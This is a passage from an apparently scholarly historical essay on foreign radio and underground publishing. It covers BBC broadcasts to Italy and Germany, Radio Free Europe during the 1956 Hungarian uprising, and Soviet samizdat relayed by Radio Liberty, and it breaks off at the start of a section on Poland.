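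The method also cannot detect persuasion that happened everywhere at once. If Radio Londra convinced people all over Italy in early 1944 that the Germans would lose, the month effects would absorb the result. The municipality effects would likewise absorb much of the influence of earlier broadcasts if years of listening had led some of the first partisans to take up arms in 1943. The study shows only that a month or two of better reception had no delayed effect on reprisals, so it gives little reason to think that persuasion was unimportant.

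Coordination is still the most plausible explanation for the immediate rise, because the BBC sent coded messages for that purpose, but the economists had no data on the messages. A more direct test would compare the dates and destinations of the messages with partisan attacks, and check whether attacks failed to happen when reception was bad. Even if the explanation is right, it applies to armed groups that already existed and had an ally to supply them, so it does not show whether a broadcast could bring together people who are each listening alone.

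### Bombs and broadcasts in Germany

Germany had no partisan brigades for the BBC to direct, so it is a better place to look for evidence of persuasion. It also had over 16 million registered radios in 1943, compared with about one million in Italy. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the shortage of radios may explain why the Italian study found no sign of persuasion, although many Italians listened in groups.

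To measure resistance in Germany, Adena and colleagues used the treason trials of almost 2,000 people before the People's Court, a Nazi political court, in 1943 and 1944. The charges ranged from defeatist remarks to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. They estimated BBC reception in 936 towns from the distance to the transmitters and the terrain in between. Their model is designed for signals that travel along the ground, so it may be inaccurate for sky-wave reception at night. But where estimated reception was better, Germans were more likely to tell American interviewers in 1945 that they had listened to London and that their own government's information was biased.

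Few of them seem to have acted on this. According to the 2021 revision of the study, a one-standard-deviation improvement in BBC availability raised the number of resistance cases by only about 0.3%, and the result is statistically weak. The BBC mattered more in combination with bombing. Doubling the bomb tonnage led to 8.3% more new cases of resistance where BBC availability was highest, but more bombing had almost no effect where availability was lowest.

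This combined effect may not be very robust. In *Bombs, Broadcasts, and Betrayal at the Home Front*, slides from an earlier stage of the research, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2016) reported a stronger effect of bombing where BBC reception was weaker, though one of their tables showed the opposite. They later changed their methods, and the 2021 version is consistent on this point.

Adena and colleagues think the broadcasts and the bombing together destroyed Germans' belief in victory, because the BBC told them they were losing the war and they could see the damage for themselves. Common knowledge may also have played a part, since people listened to the BBC in private but knew that their neighbours had seen the bomb damage too. The trial records are not enough to separate these explanations, and they omit any resistance that the police never discovered.

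No mass uprising followed in Germany. Adena and colleagues attribute this to the Gestapo, which had crushed the organised opposition before the war, so Germans persuaded by the BBC had almost no group to join.

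## Radio Free Europe and the Hungarian uprising of 1956

On 23 October 1956 students marched through Budapest to demand reforms from Hungary's communist government, and within days much of the country was in revolt. Radio Free Europe, a station in Munich that the CIA secretly funded, broadcast to Hungary almost around the clock until well after Soviet troops had crushed the rebels. The station helped Hungarians learn what people in other towns were demanding. Many Hungarians also came to believe the West would rescue them, which the US government never intended to do.

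### A home station based abroad

The political scientist Robert Holt's *Radio Free Europe* (1958) describes the station as the work of private American citizens, who founded it in December 1949. It went on the air seven months later with one small transmitter and a daily half-hour programme. Eight years later it had 29 powerful transmitters, a staff of about 2,000 and almost 3,000 hours of programmes a week for five countries.

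The CIA provided $16 million of Radio Free Europe's $21 million budget for 1956, according to historian Johanna Granville's *Radio Free Europe's Impact on the Kremlin in the Hungarian Crisis* (2004). A public fundraising campaign, the Crusade for Freedom, supplied the rest and made the station look private, so the US government could disown anything the station broadcast. A former American information official told Holt that this deniability was one of the station's unique advantages.

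Radio Free Europe had a separate service for each country, staffed by émigrés. Hungarian journalists wrote and edited the programmes of the Hungarian service, the Voice of Free Hungary, under loose American supervision. It broadcast news, music, comedy and political commentary from early morning until past midnight. A Hungarian lawyer told the station's researchers that it was like "a secret broadcasting station operating in Hungary", while the BBC and the Voice of America spoke for their governments.

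The station's parent organisation also sent more than 100 million leaflets into Hungary by balloon between March 1954 and March 1956. The best-known campaign, Operation Focus, began in the autumn of 1954 and urged Hungarians to press their government for twelve reforms. Its stickers carried the number 12 and the letters NEM, which stood for "National Opposition Movement" and also spell the Hungarian word for "no". Granville writes that both signs appeared everywhere in Hungary, much as the V had in occupied Europe.

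Operation Focus's leaflets infuriated Imre Nagy, a reform-minded communist who was then prime minister. Hardliners removed him in 1955, but the protesters of October 1956 wanted him back. Granville thinks Nagy's angry reaction left American diplomats wary of him.

### How jamming works and why it leaks

Jamming works only where the noise arrives about as strongly as the programme. A transmitter inside a city can easily drown out a distant station, but its ground signal fades over a few dozen kilometres. A distant jammer can cover a wider area by bouncing noise off the ionosphere, as the BBC bounced its programmes to Italy, but the noise arrives more weakly.

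One short-wave transmitter in Portugal could reach all of Hungary, but a government that relied on local jammers needed a separate jammer in every city for each frequency the station used. Blocking five frequencies in ten cities would take fifty jammers. This helps explain why jamming cost more than broadcasting.

Local jamming left gaps in the countryside. Distant jamming failed at times around sunrise and sunset, when changes in the ionosphere meant that noise from one direction might miss Hungary while a programme from another got through. Granville reports that Soviet jamming was least effective very early in the morning and very late at night.

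Hungarian officials ran their jamming secretly from Post Office No. 118 in Budapest. Its head, Gusztáv Gogolyák, later said that listeners could hear Radio Free Europe clearly by 24 October, the day after the uprising began. But dozens of foreign and domestic stations were broadcasting in Hungarian by then, and people could not always tell which one they were hearing.

### What Hungarians heard

The demonstration on 23 October turned into a revolt after the security police fired on the crowd. The government brought in Soviet troops and made Nagy prime minister overnight. Rebels took over Radio Budapest and local stations in at least nine towns. Most of the local stations had weak transmitters. Radio Free Europe set up a unit in Vienna to listen to these stations, and its announcers read the stations' reports to the whole country. The US government had authorised this.

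On 26 October students in Miskolc, in the north-east, broadcast eighteen demands on their local radio station, and Radio Free Europe repeated them. A programme on 1 November reported that a new council in western Hungary supported the strikes, that a bishop had prayed for dead rebels and that people were calling for Hungary to leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Such programmes could show a listener in the south that people far away wanted the same things.

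Listeners could also assume that others had heard the same reports. János Berecz, a former leading ideologist of the Hungarian Communist Party, recalled a radio "in practically every window", in offices and among the rebels. He blamed the station for needless deaths and so had a reason to exaggerate its audience, but in surveys most refugees also said they had listened. The relays therefore came close to making the rebels' demands common knowledge across the country.

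The station's own commentaries were much less restrained. The historian A. Ross Johnson (2006), in *Setting the Record Straight*, defends the station against most of the later charges, but says its attacks on Nagy "cannot be justified by any standard". On 25 October Andor Gellért, who headed the Hungarian service, said that Nagy had covered his hands in Hungarian blood, and called his agreement to the Soviet invasion one of the greatest acts of treachery in Hungary's history. In fact Ernő Gerő, the party leader, had asked for the troops. Nagy did not make this clear until 30 October, and communications with Hungary were so poor that almost everyone in the West had believed Gerő's version.

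Some broadcasters gave military advice. One, Borsányi, told listeners how to cut railway and telephone lines, and suggested that the Soviets could bring in only about four divisions. On 30 October a freelance contributor, Gyula Litterati, explained how to fight tanks and make a Molotov cocktail. Another commentator told the rebels to keep their weapons.

The fighting had mostly paused by 31 October. That day the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* published an offer to negotiate over the Soviet troops in Hungary, but Soviet leaders secretly decided to crush the revolt. Nagy announced on 1 November that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact and become neutral. The Soviet army attacked before dawn on 4 November.

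Later that day Zoltán Thury, an editor at the Hungarian service, read out a review of the Western press. It quoted an article in the London *Observer*, written before the attack, which predicted that the United States would come under irresistible pressure to send military help if the Hungarians held out for three or four days. The article said that Congress could not vote for war before the presidential election on Tuesday, 6 November, and referred to the Hungarians fighting on until Wednesday. Thury added that in Western capitals "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy is expected at any hour".

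### Who examined the broadcasts

The CIA was still funding Radio Free Europe when its director, Allen Dulles, reported to Eisenhower on the station's conduct in November. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the President*, Dulles wrote that the station had neither incited the revolution nor offered hope of American military help "directly or by implication". He admitted that it had given some tactical advice and had sometimes urged the rebels' demands instead of only reporting them.

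Dulles had seen only the scripts available at the time, and Thury's broadcast contradicts the conclusion about military help. The CIA later had three Hungarian-speaking employees listen to the tapes from 23 October to 4 November. According to Dulles, they too found no incitement and no promise of military intervention.

The State Department's assessment of 13 November was not independent of the CIA. According to the Wilson Center's summary of *US Government Appraisal of Radio Free Europe Broadcasts* (Meyer, 1956), Cord Meyer, the CIA official responsible for the station, objected to the first draft and helped prepare the final one. The West German foreign ministry borrowed the recordings and conducted its own review, which reportedly cleared the station of promising military help but criticised some programmes on lesser grounds.

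The harshest review came from William Griffith, the station's own political adviser in Munich. He graded 308 programmes from 23 October to 23 November, about 70% of the station's output apart from news. He gave 78 an A, 93 a B, 81 a C, 37 a D and 19 an F. A little over half were good or excellent, and 18% were poor or failing, but Griffith concluded that the bad and mediocre programmes had overshadowed the good ones.

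These grades measured how well programmes met the station's standards, not how listeners understood them. Griffith was also judging work that his own office was supposed to guide. He did not count the personal attacks on Nagy as breaches of policy, though Johnson thinks they plainly were.

### Did the station incite the revolt?

In the months before the uprising, Radio Free Europe recommended gradual reform. In August one programme suggested that Hungary's leaders learn from the Polish communists, who had concluded after riots in Poznań that they needed to make changes. In early October another discussed the independence of judges. Johnson found no broadcast before 23 October that called for insurrection. Even Granville, one of Radio Free Europe's sharpest critics, agrees that the station did not cause the revolution.

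Radio Free Europe spread news that made the government's position more difficult. In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech, and that summer Western stations broadcast the text. Mátyás Rákosi, then Hungary's party leader, complained that without Western radio the Hungarian people would never have heard it in full. Radio Free Europe also covered the unrest in Poland, which encouraged the Budapest students. The broadcasts probably helped people see that change was possible, but the students themselves decided to march.

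### Did it promise military help?

The station's rules had long forbidden any such promise. A directive of December 1951 warned broadcasters that raising hopes of armed intervention would do listeners "a cruel disservice". Johnson counts Thury's press review as the only breach among more than 500 programmes in the month of the uprising. Two other stations did promise armed help. Radio Madrid, staffed by right-wing exiles, said that Western volunteers were massing on the border, and a Russian émigré station claimed that former Hungarian soldiers were preparing to join the fight. Listeners may have thought these claims came from Radio Free Europe.

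Johnson's count is probably too generous. On 29 October a Radio Free Europe correspondent, Katalin Hunyadi, reported on support for Hungary in Cleveland, Ohio. Johnson cites a report by Hunyadi that day as accurate news about Western sympathy, and mentions a demonstration of 5,000 people. In what appears to be the same report, quoted by Granville, Hunyadi said that Hungarians and Americans there were giving their names because they wanted to go and fight the Soviets. A listener under fire could easily have heard this as news that help was on its way, although it was not a promise by the US government.

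Radio Free Europe commissioned a survey of 1,000 Hungarian refugees in Austria, which a research company published in February 1957. Ninety per cent had listened to foreign radio during the uprising, and 81% of those listeners (about 73% of the whole sample) had often listened to Radio Free Europe. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Johnson reports that nearly 40% had the impression from Western broadcasts that American forces would fight for Hungary. In a longer paper, Johnson puts the figure at half and refers to American rather than Western broadcasts.

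By either figure, the impression was common, at least among refugees. They had fled after the revolt was defeated, and may have been more involved in it, or more bitter about it, than those who stayed. They had also heard several stations, so we can't determine from the survey how much of the impression came from Radio Free Europe.

### Did it prolong the fighting?

Granville argues that the rebels were so badly outnumbered that, without Thury's message, they might have concluded that they would die for nothing if they kept fighting. Soviet forces killed about 2,500 Hungarians. In interviews kept in a Budapest archive, many former fighters said the broadcasts had made a strong impression on them.

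But Thury's message came after the final Soviet attack had begun, and the Soviets were firmly in control by 7 November, according to Byrne (2002), who edited a collection of documents on the revolt for the National Security Archive. The message could therefore have affected only a few days of the main battle and some scattered resistance afterwards. One rebel told Johnson that they had been too busy fighting in the streets to listen to the radio.

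The earlier advice to keep weapons and fight tanks may have mattered more, because it aired during a lull when rebels were deciding whether to disarm. No one has compared places in Hungary with good and bad reception, as economists did for wartime Italy. The broadcasts plausibly led to deaths, but nobody can say how many.

Granville also suggests that the station made the Soviet attack more likely. Its on-air abuse of Nagy may have persuaded Moscow that he had lost control, and by relaying demands that Hungary leave the Warsaw Pact and disband the security police, it may have increased the pressure on him to agree. On 27 October the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, did report leaflets in Budapest that called Nagy a traitor.

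The evidence that this affected the Soviet decision is thin, as Granville largely concedes. In the surviving notes of the Soviet leaders' meetings, the clearest complaint about foreign radio comes from a Hungarian minister on 2 November, two days after the Soviet leaders had decided to attack. Byrne's account stresses other reasons for the decision. Soviet leaders believed that communist rule in Hungary was collapsing and that the revolt might spread to neighbouring countries. They also feared looking weak just after Britain, France and Israel had attacked Egypt.

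Kinder treatment by Radio Free Europe probably would not have saved Nagy. Its Polish service had given limited support that October to Władysław Gomułka, a reformist communist whom Moscow eventually accepted. But Gomułka controlled a functioning party and government, while Nagy's was collapsing and Hungarians were demanding free elections. Nagy took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy on 4 November. Soviet officers arrested him when he left, and Hungary's new government later executed him.

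### How accurate news created false hope

Johnson thinks the station's good programmes did more than its bad ones to make listeners believe that rescue would come. Correspondents truthfully reported large demonstrations in New York, blood donations from Finland and speeches at the United Nations. Listeners who regarded the station as an authoritative voice of the United States could easily conclude that a country so moved by their cause would not let it fail. Pretending that the station was private did little to prevent this.

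Holt quotes a refugee from James Michener's book *The Bridge at Andau* who had thought that if America could reach Hungary with balloons carrying medals and leaflets, it could also drop supplies in a revolution. Holt blames the US government, which had spoken for years of liberating Eastern Europe without any plan for doing it. Eisenhower had concluded that the United States could do little for the rebels without risking a world war.

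A false belief that help is coming can't be common knowledge, because knowledge has to be true, but it can spread in much the same way. Anna hears a broadcast about the crowds in New York and thinks that help may be coming. Ben, who heard the same broadcast, tells her he is certain it is. She takes his confidence as further evidence, and her neighbours take hers the same way, although they are all relying on one broadcast. Soon everyone on the street expects to be rescued and knows that the others do too. If each person will fight only as long as the others do, this mistake can keep them all fighting.

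Hungarian listeners could check some of what they heard on Radio Free Europe. When the station reported that workers in Győr were on strike, a listener elsewhere could compare this with the anger and strikes in her own town, but she had no similar way to test a guess about what Eisenhower would do.

Johnson argues that the station could not have corrected the mistake on its own authority, because no Western leader had publicly ruled out military help. That seems too forgiving. The BBC told Hungarians in a commentary that Britain could not intervene directly because this would mean a world war. On 9 November Jan Nowak, the head of Radio Free Europe's own Polish service, told Poles that the United States was too far away to protect them from a Soviet attack. The Hungarian service could have said something similar before 4 November, though people who badly wanted help might not have believed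 it.

### What the station changed

The American managers in Munich had assumed the Hungarian editors understood the station's policy and would follow it. Only one of these managers spoke Hungarian, so they knew little about what the station was broadcasting. Gellért was ill, and some of the worst scripts came from his senior editors. The New York headquarters did not object to the attacks on Nagy until 2 November, ten days into the revolt. Radio Liberty, the sister station for the Soviet Union, had temporarily banned commentary on Hungary and kept to news.

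In early 1957 Radio Free Europe replaced Gellért and his deputy and dismissed twelve others, including Thury. From April, New York and Munich jointly agreed on binding weekly directives, which replaced looser guidance that one American had usually written alone. In 1958 a new unit in Munich began reviewing political programmes as they went out. The balloon flights had stopped in the autumn of 1956 and did not resume.

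Radio Free Europe's managers rejected proposals to approve every script in advance, which would have been impractical and would have undermined the émigrés whose knowledge made the station valuable. Instead, during crises, they discussed important programmes with the editors before broadcast. They also banned tactical advice, on the principle that a foreign station should give people the information they need but never instruct them how to act.

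When Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Radio Free Europe did not report the occasional calls there for violent resistance, even when Western newspapers printed them. It could still repeat the demands and plans of peaceful opponents inside a country, as it later did in Poland, but it left them to choose the time and place.

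## Soviet samizdat and its return by radio, 1968–1983

In April 1968 the Moscow poet Natalia Gorbanevskaya typed the first issue of *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin about arrests, political trials and labour camps. Readers retyped it for their friends, and some copies reached the West, where Radio Liberty read them out in Russian to listeners across the Soviet Union. In a return broadcast such as this, a foreign station takes material that people have smuggled or telephoned out of a country and reads it back to listeners there.

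In 1956 Radio Free Europe's broadcasts to Hungary mixed the demands of Hungarian towns with the opinions of émigré editors in Munich. Émigrés in Munich also staffed Radio Liberty, but when they broadcast samizdat back to the Soviet Union, they read out what people there had written. This made the criticism harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda.

### Six copies at a time

To make samizdat, a typist stacked several sheets of paper with carbon paper between them and rolled the stack into a typewriter. Each keystroke printed a letter on the top sheet and pressed carbon onto the sheets below. Ann Komaromi, a scholar of samizdat, told Kristen Alfaro in an interview that thin onionskin paper worked best and was easy to hide, but people often had to use whatever they could find. Most of the typists who made exact copies for authors and editors were women, some of them paid.

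The *Chronicle*'s typists made six copies at a time, one on top and five carbons, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, a page on the website that collects its English translations. If Anna types an issue once and gives the copies to six friends, and each of them does the same for six more people, the friends add 36 copies. A third round adds 216, for a total of 258, although nobody has typed the issue more than once. The tenth round alone would produce more than 60 million.

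Real circulation was far below this, though nobody could count it. In *Judgement in Moscow* (Bukovsky Archive), the former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky thought that the readers of all samizdat "certainly ran into the millions", but admitted that an exact figure was impossible. The book also reproduces secret Soviet documents, including one from January 1971 in which the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported that his officers had identified roughly 300 people producing uncensored texts in Moscow, Leningrad and other cities.

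If all 300 had typed the same issue of the *Chronicle* once, they would have made 1,800 copies. The KGB certainly missed many people. But even with ten readers per copy, reaching a million people would have taken 100,000 copies, and typists would have had to type the issue nearly 17,000 times. An issue therefore probably had thousands of readers on paper, or perhaps tens of thousands.

Growth was slow partly because issues took so much work to type. The issues that had reached the West by 1970 ran to 20 or 30 typed pages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Underground Periodicals Tell How It* (1970). At ten minutes a page, a 30-page issue takes five hours.

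The lower copies were also faint. The newspaper found that photographs of third or fourth carbons were not very clear. A reader with a poor copy might follow the story but misread a surname, and everyone who retyped that copy would repeat the mistake. *Chronicle's reliability & accuracy* (1969), a note by the editors from April of that year, warned that errors in names, dates and numbers grew with each retyping, and that readers could not correct them from the context as they could an ordinary misprint.

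Fear slowed copying further. Vera Chalidze, who retyped the *Chronicle* in Moscow in her twenties, found it exciting to take part in something forbidden. But she was anxious whenever she carried a copy, because the KGB might be following her to the next reader (Brown, 2017, *Underground News in the USSR*).

People gave copies only to those they trusted, so samizdat soon reached few new readers. If Anna's six friends all know one another, most of the people they would trust with a copy have already seen one. The third round might then reach a dozen new readers, instead of the 216 it would reach if each reader passed the text to six new people.

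A carbon copy had one advantage over a broadcast heard alone. Someone reading a faint fifth copy could tell that clearer copies existed and that other people were probably reading the same words, though not who they were or how many.

### A bulletin with no address

The United Nations had declared 1968 a year for human rights, and Gorbanevskaya put this on the *Chronicle*'s title page. The first issue dealt mainly with the trial of four people for samizdat. Alexander Ginzburg, who had compiled a record of an earlier trial of two writers, received five years in a labour camp. Yuri Galanskov, who had edited an almanac of poetry and politics, received seven. Their typist, Vera Lashkova, received one year, which she had already served, according to Time's *Russia Off with the Mask*.

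Mario Corti writes in *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat* that at least 700 people signed petitions for the four, and that many of them lost their jobs or university places. Corti later worked on the samizdat collection at Radio Liberty.

The *Chronicle*'s editors, several of them scientists, wrote in a dry and exact style. They labelled unconfirmed reports as rumours and printed corrections, some of which appear in *The "Chronicle" about itself*. In March 1971 they withdrew a claim, made two and a half years earlier, that Czech newspapers had vanished from Moscow bookstalls before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The papers had been on sale until the day of the invasion, but more people than usual had been buying them. In another correction, they noted that a trial report had called the defence lawyer the prosecutor.

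Accuracy was also a legal defence, because Soviet law punished "knowingly false fabrications" about the state. In 1973 three activists refused to help investigators, arguing that no court had ever proved samizdat information false, but this argument did not prevent convictions.

The editors stayed anonymous, so people could send them news only back through the chain of readers. *Human Rights Year continues* (1968) warned readers not to trace the whole chain themselves, "or else you will be taken for a police informer".

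Suppose the chain runs from an editor to Anna, then to Ben, then to Clara. If the police find an issue in Clara's flat, they may get her to name Ben, but she can't name Anna because she doesn't know Anna is involved. The police would have to make Ben talk too to get closer to the editor.

This arrangement lasted 15 years. The editors prepared 65 issues, of which 63 circulated. The KGB confiscated Issue 59 in 1980 shortly before it was finished. Issue 65 never circulated, and the KGB arrested its editor, Yuri Shikhanovich, in November 1983.

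### How the KGB traced typists

A typewriter usually has small faults, such as a crooked letter, that appear in everything typed on it. Early in 1973 some local authorities in Lithuania ordered offices, farms and religious communities to send in a typing sample from every typewriter, including privately owned ones, with its brand and serial number. The Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania, a samizdat journal, published the order and interpreted it as an attempt by the secret police to find out who was copying religious texts and to intimidate everybody else.

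*Tracking down writers of anonymous letters and leaflets, 1957-74*, from Vasili Mitrokhin's notes (2007), describes a KGB investigation in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The KGB established that leaflets scattered there in November 1969 and April 1970 had been typed on the same foreign-made portable typewriter. Its officers guessed from the wording that the author was between 17 and 20 years old. They narrowed the suspects to 176 students, and local witnesses led them to a member of a group called Free Russia. The group's two leaders, who had written the leaflets, were in their early twenties.

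Tracing a typewriter by its typeface was less useful with the *Chronicle*. A confiscated copy might be the fourth retyping of an issue, so its crooked letters would lead only to the last typist. The KGB needed people to talk to get from the typist to the editors.

The KGB opened an investigation of the *Chronicle*, known as Case 24, with searches and arrests in several cities in January 1972. Later that year it arrested Pyotr Yakir and Victor Krasin, two of the bulletin's contributors, who broke down and cooperated. According to Brown, the KGB had threatened them with the death penalty.

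Investigators then brought suspects face to face with people who had testified against them. D. Markov, from Obninsk, had denied retyping the *Chronicle* but admitted it when Yakir repeated the accusation in front of him, according to *Case 24 (part one)* (1972). Yuly Kim, Yakir's son-in-law, held out against three accusers, including Yakir.

The next instalment, *Case 24 (part two)* (1973), describes other methods. The KGB took handwriting samples and played one suspect a recording of his telephone calls with Yakir. It also brought Stasis Jakas from the camp where he was serving two years to testify that he had received the *Chronicle* from Kim.

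A few people tried to copy samizdat faster. Prosecutors accused Alexander Bolonkin and a man named Balakirev of duplicating the *Chronicle* and other texts, partly on a home-made rotary press, according to *Bolonkin & Balakirev Trial, November 1973* (1973). Such a press could make far more than six copies at once, but it was hard to pass off as a tool for writing letters.

### The break of 1972–1974

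The KGB also put pressure on editors it had not caught. In November 1972 it let Yakir's daughter Irina visit him in prison. He told her that every new issue would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and lead to more arrests. The investigators in the room added that the people they arrested would not necessarily have worked on the issue.

On 3 January 1973 the KGB arrested an engineer, Irina Belogorodskaya. An investigator told her husband that she was arrested because No 27 of the Chronicle of Current Events had appeared, although the KGB knew she had not helped to produce it. In prison she refused to testify at first, but later incriminated several others. The KGB released her after eleven months.

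The KGB threatened to imprison somebody else if the editors continued. It could do this without knowing who the editors were, so anonymity could not protect them from the threat. They stopped publishing after No 27.

Yakir and Krasin pleaded guilty in August 1973. By then the KGB had questioned more than 200 people, and the case filled 150 volumes, according to *The Trial of Yakir & Krasin, Aug 1973* (1973). The court sentenced each man to three years in prison and three in exile. Four days later they repented before foreign journalists, and Soviet television showed part of the event. Dissidents who watched could be sure that their friends had also seen two leading members of the movement give in. A higher court then reduced the prison terms to roughly the time already served.

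The editors resumed publication in May 1974 with Nos 28, 29 and 30, which were dated 1972 and 1973. In *To readers of the "Chronicle"* (1972), the statement that opens No 28, they called the threats a "tactic of hostages". They had concluded that silence would help the tactic succeed.

Three activists, Sergei Kovalyov, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich, handed the new issues to foreign journalists and openly named themselves as distributors. They may have hoped that the KGB would have less reason to arrest bystanders. Kovalyov was in custody by the end of the year and received seven years in a labour camp. Khodorovich left the country under pressure in 1977. The KGB arrested Velikanova in 1979, and a court later sentenced her to five years in a camp and five in exile.

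### From a Moscow typewriter to the radio

American and Canadian diplomats helped to carry the *Chronicle* out of the country, as did travellers from Eastern Europe. No 26 began to circulate in Moscow around 24 July 1972, and Amnesty International's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1972) noted that it reached the West unusually soon afterwards. The editors gave No 28 directly to foreign correspondents.

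Radio Liberty set up a unit for samizdat in Munich in 1968. Corti denies a historian's claim that the station ran agents to smuggle texts out. He says the unit waited for émigrés, scholars and organisations such as Amnesty to send them, usually as photocopies. Corti was defending his former workplace, but the scarcity of originals in its archive fits his account. The originals it did receive included secret recordings of trials and cigarette paper covered in tiny handwriting that nobody else had had time to decipher.

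The unit gave each text it selected a number beginning with AS, for *Arkhiv Samizdata* (Samizdat Archive). It had reproduced about 3,000 texts by the end of 1971 and more than 6,500 by 1992. Its head, Peter Dornan, wanted his staff to retype every document and check its names, facts and quotations. They compared texts with Soviet newspapers, transcripts of Soviet broadcasts and their own files on dissidents and officials. One card index linked investigators, judges and camp guards to the people they had persecuted. The staff gave new issues of the *Chronicle* top priority because they contained so few mistakes.

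On 6 June 1974, within weeks of the editors' press conference, a presenter who did not give her name read from No 28 of the *Chronicle* for 22 minutes. The Blinken OSA Archivum holds the recording as *Letters And Documents / Chronicle of Current Events. Issue 28* (1974). The extracts covered Case 24, Yakir and Krasin. Listeners who had seen the two men repent on television but had never held a copy of the *Chronicle* could now hear how the KGB had used them against their friends.

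Some listeners turned broadcasts back into samizdat. The KGB reported in December 1976 that many of the students its officers had warned about their behaviour had confessed to taping forbidden texts off the air or typing them out. One of these texts was a 1968 essay on peace and intellectual freedom by the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

A New York Times correspondent in Moscow had refused a typescript of that essay, suspecting a forgery. The dissident Andrei Amalrik gave another copy to a Dutch correspondent, Karel van het Reve, whose newspaper published it. Foreign radio stations then broadcast the essay, and Soviet students typed copies from what they heard. The students' confessions should be treated with some caution, however, because blaming the radio let them avoid naming the friend who had lent them a copy.

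Texts also came back as printed books, called tamizdat (from *tam*, "there"). Émigrés and their supporters ran Russian-language publishing houses in Paris, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and the United States. After the *Chronicle* reappeared in May 1974, Khronika Press in New York reprinted it in Russian, eventually in up to 1,200 copies an issue, most of them meant for the Soviet Union. Printed books did not fade or gather new errors, but someone had to carry them across the border.

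The Soviet authorities responded by claiming that Radio Liberty wrote samizdat itself. In December 1973 the magazine *Ogonyok* attributed a political programme by anonymous "democrats" to the station. But prosecutors had just charged Bolonkin and Balakirev with copying that programme inside the country, and Yakir had told investigators that an acquaintance had brought it to Moscow from the Baltic region. According to Corti, authors who have since become known were all living in the Soviet Union at the time.

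### How many people heard it

Hoover Institution figures put Radio Liberty's weekly reach at 9% of Soviet adults in 1973–74, when it broadcast No 28. It fell to 4% in 1977–78 and recovered to 7% in 1979–80. The Voice of America, which the government had stopped jamming, reached 15% to 19%. Each estimate was based on 2,200 to 2,900 Radio Liberty interviews with Soviet travellers. The researchers improved their methods during the decade, so the apparent fall may not be real.

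Nine per cent of adults was well over ten million people, but the audience for a single reading was much smaller. In the first estimates, for 1970–72, about a quarter of Radio Liberty's weekly listeners tuned in on a typical day. If the same proportion held in 1974, the daily audience would have been a little over 2% of adults, or a few million people. Even a small part of that audience would have outnumbered the people who could plausibly have read the text on paper.

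Soviet sociologists' own surveys gave similar results for Western radio as a whole. Parta (2007) compares them with Radio Liberty's research for 1979 to 1981, and all the weekly figures fall between 20% and 27%. The sociologists also surveyed young people in Moscow and found that 32% of students and 59% of those aged 16 to 18 listened to foreign stations at least once or twice a week. People answering an official Soviet survey had reason to hide their listening, so these figures are unlikely to be too high.

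The radio audience was still not typical of the country. Urban men between 30 and 50 with at least a secondary education predominated, and listening was lowest in Central Asia, Moldavia and provincial Russia, according to Parta's summary of the research (2007). But listeners tended to discuss what they heard, so some of the news spread further by word of mouth.

### Backbone or closed circle?

Ludmila Alexeyeva, a dissident who became the movement's historian, called samizdat the backbone of Soviet dissent, according to University of Toronto Libraries. The *Chronicle*'s growing range of subjects supports this. It first covered Moscow trials and later Crimean Tatars deported under Stalin, Baptists, Lithuanian Catholics and Jews who wanted to emigrate. These groups lived far apart and had different grievances, but the encyclopedia entry *Chronicle of Current Events* credits the bulletin with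 drawing them into an informal nationwide organisation. Ukrainians and Lithuanians also started similar periodicals.

But samizdat on paper rarely left educated circles in Moscow and other large cities, as Corti acknowledges, and it did not reach everyone in those circles. Mikhail Delone, a young Moscow teacher who emigrated in 1975, said he had relied on Western radio because samizdat never seemed to reach him.

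In 1970 The Christian Science Monitor took the government's "relative indifference" as a sign that it did not consider samizdat very dangerous. The secret documents contradict this, at least for 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee discussed samizdat in January, April and June. But the leaders' concern does not prove that samizdat influenced many people. In his memorandum, Andropov worried mainly about like-minded people coming together around the texts, which is close to what Alexeyeva admired.

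Some samizdat writers thought the dissident movement had limited itself. In an anonymous 1982 essay, the Novosibirsk mathematician Abram Fet complained of its "legalistic squabbling" and recommended combining open opposition with underground work. The journal *Varianty* wanted dissidents to approach ordinary workers with practical social programmes.

Bukovsky answered that he and his friends had never expected to bring down the government. They wanted to stop being accomplices in its crimes and to show that it broke its own laws. By that standard, a small readership was not a failure, but it does mean that the *Chronicle* offered little to coordinate around. The *Chronicle* reported what the authorities had done and left readers to decide how to respond, without proposing a time or place to gather.

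Its news could also discourage people from protesting. Suppose Anna hears in a Radio Liberty report that an engineer in another city has protested against a trial and gone to a labour camp for it. She learns that a stranger shares her opinion, but also what happened to him for expressing it. Other listeners learn the same, so each has more reason to think both that many people are angry and that those people will stay at home.

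Foreign radio inspired some people with no connection to Moscow's intellectuals. By early 1970, fourteen people in the Black Sea town of Tuapse had formed a "Club to Fight for Democracy". Most were schoolchildren of 15 or 16. Before the KGB found them, they filled handwritten magazines with verse and with articles based on foreign broadcasts, chalked slogans on fences and distributed more than 40 leaflets. The KGB's files describe other small groups of young people but contain no sign that the groups knew of one another.

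Foreign radio had more trouble persuading Soviet citizens to sympathise with Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union founded in 1980. Parta attributes this to a sense of threat, which the Soviet media encouraged. Some workers took Poland as an example anyway. A samizdat report describes strikes at a bus factory in Pavlovo, east of Moscow, in 1981 and 1982. At secret meetings the workers passed round the slogan that if the managers raised the production norms, "we'll do the same as in Poland".

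## Radio Free Europe and the Polish opposition, 1976–1989

In July 1980 workers across Poland went on strike over meat prices, and the government censored the news to stop it from spreading. Strikers telephoned a flat in Warsaw, dissidents there passed the news to Western journalists, and Radio Free Europe could broadcast it to the whole country that evening. News in the Soviet *Chronicle* had taken weeks to get out of the country and back in a similar way. That news was mostly about arrests and trials, whereas Polish workers often learned from the reports that a strike had won a pay rise.

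### Jacek Kuroń's telephone

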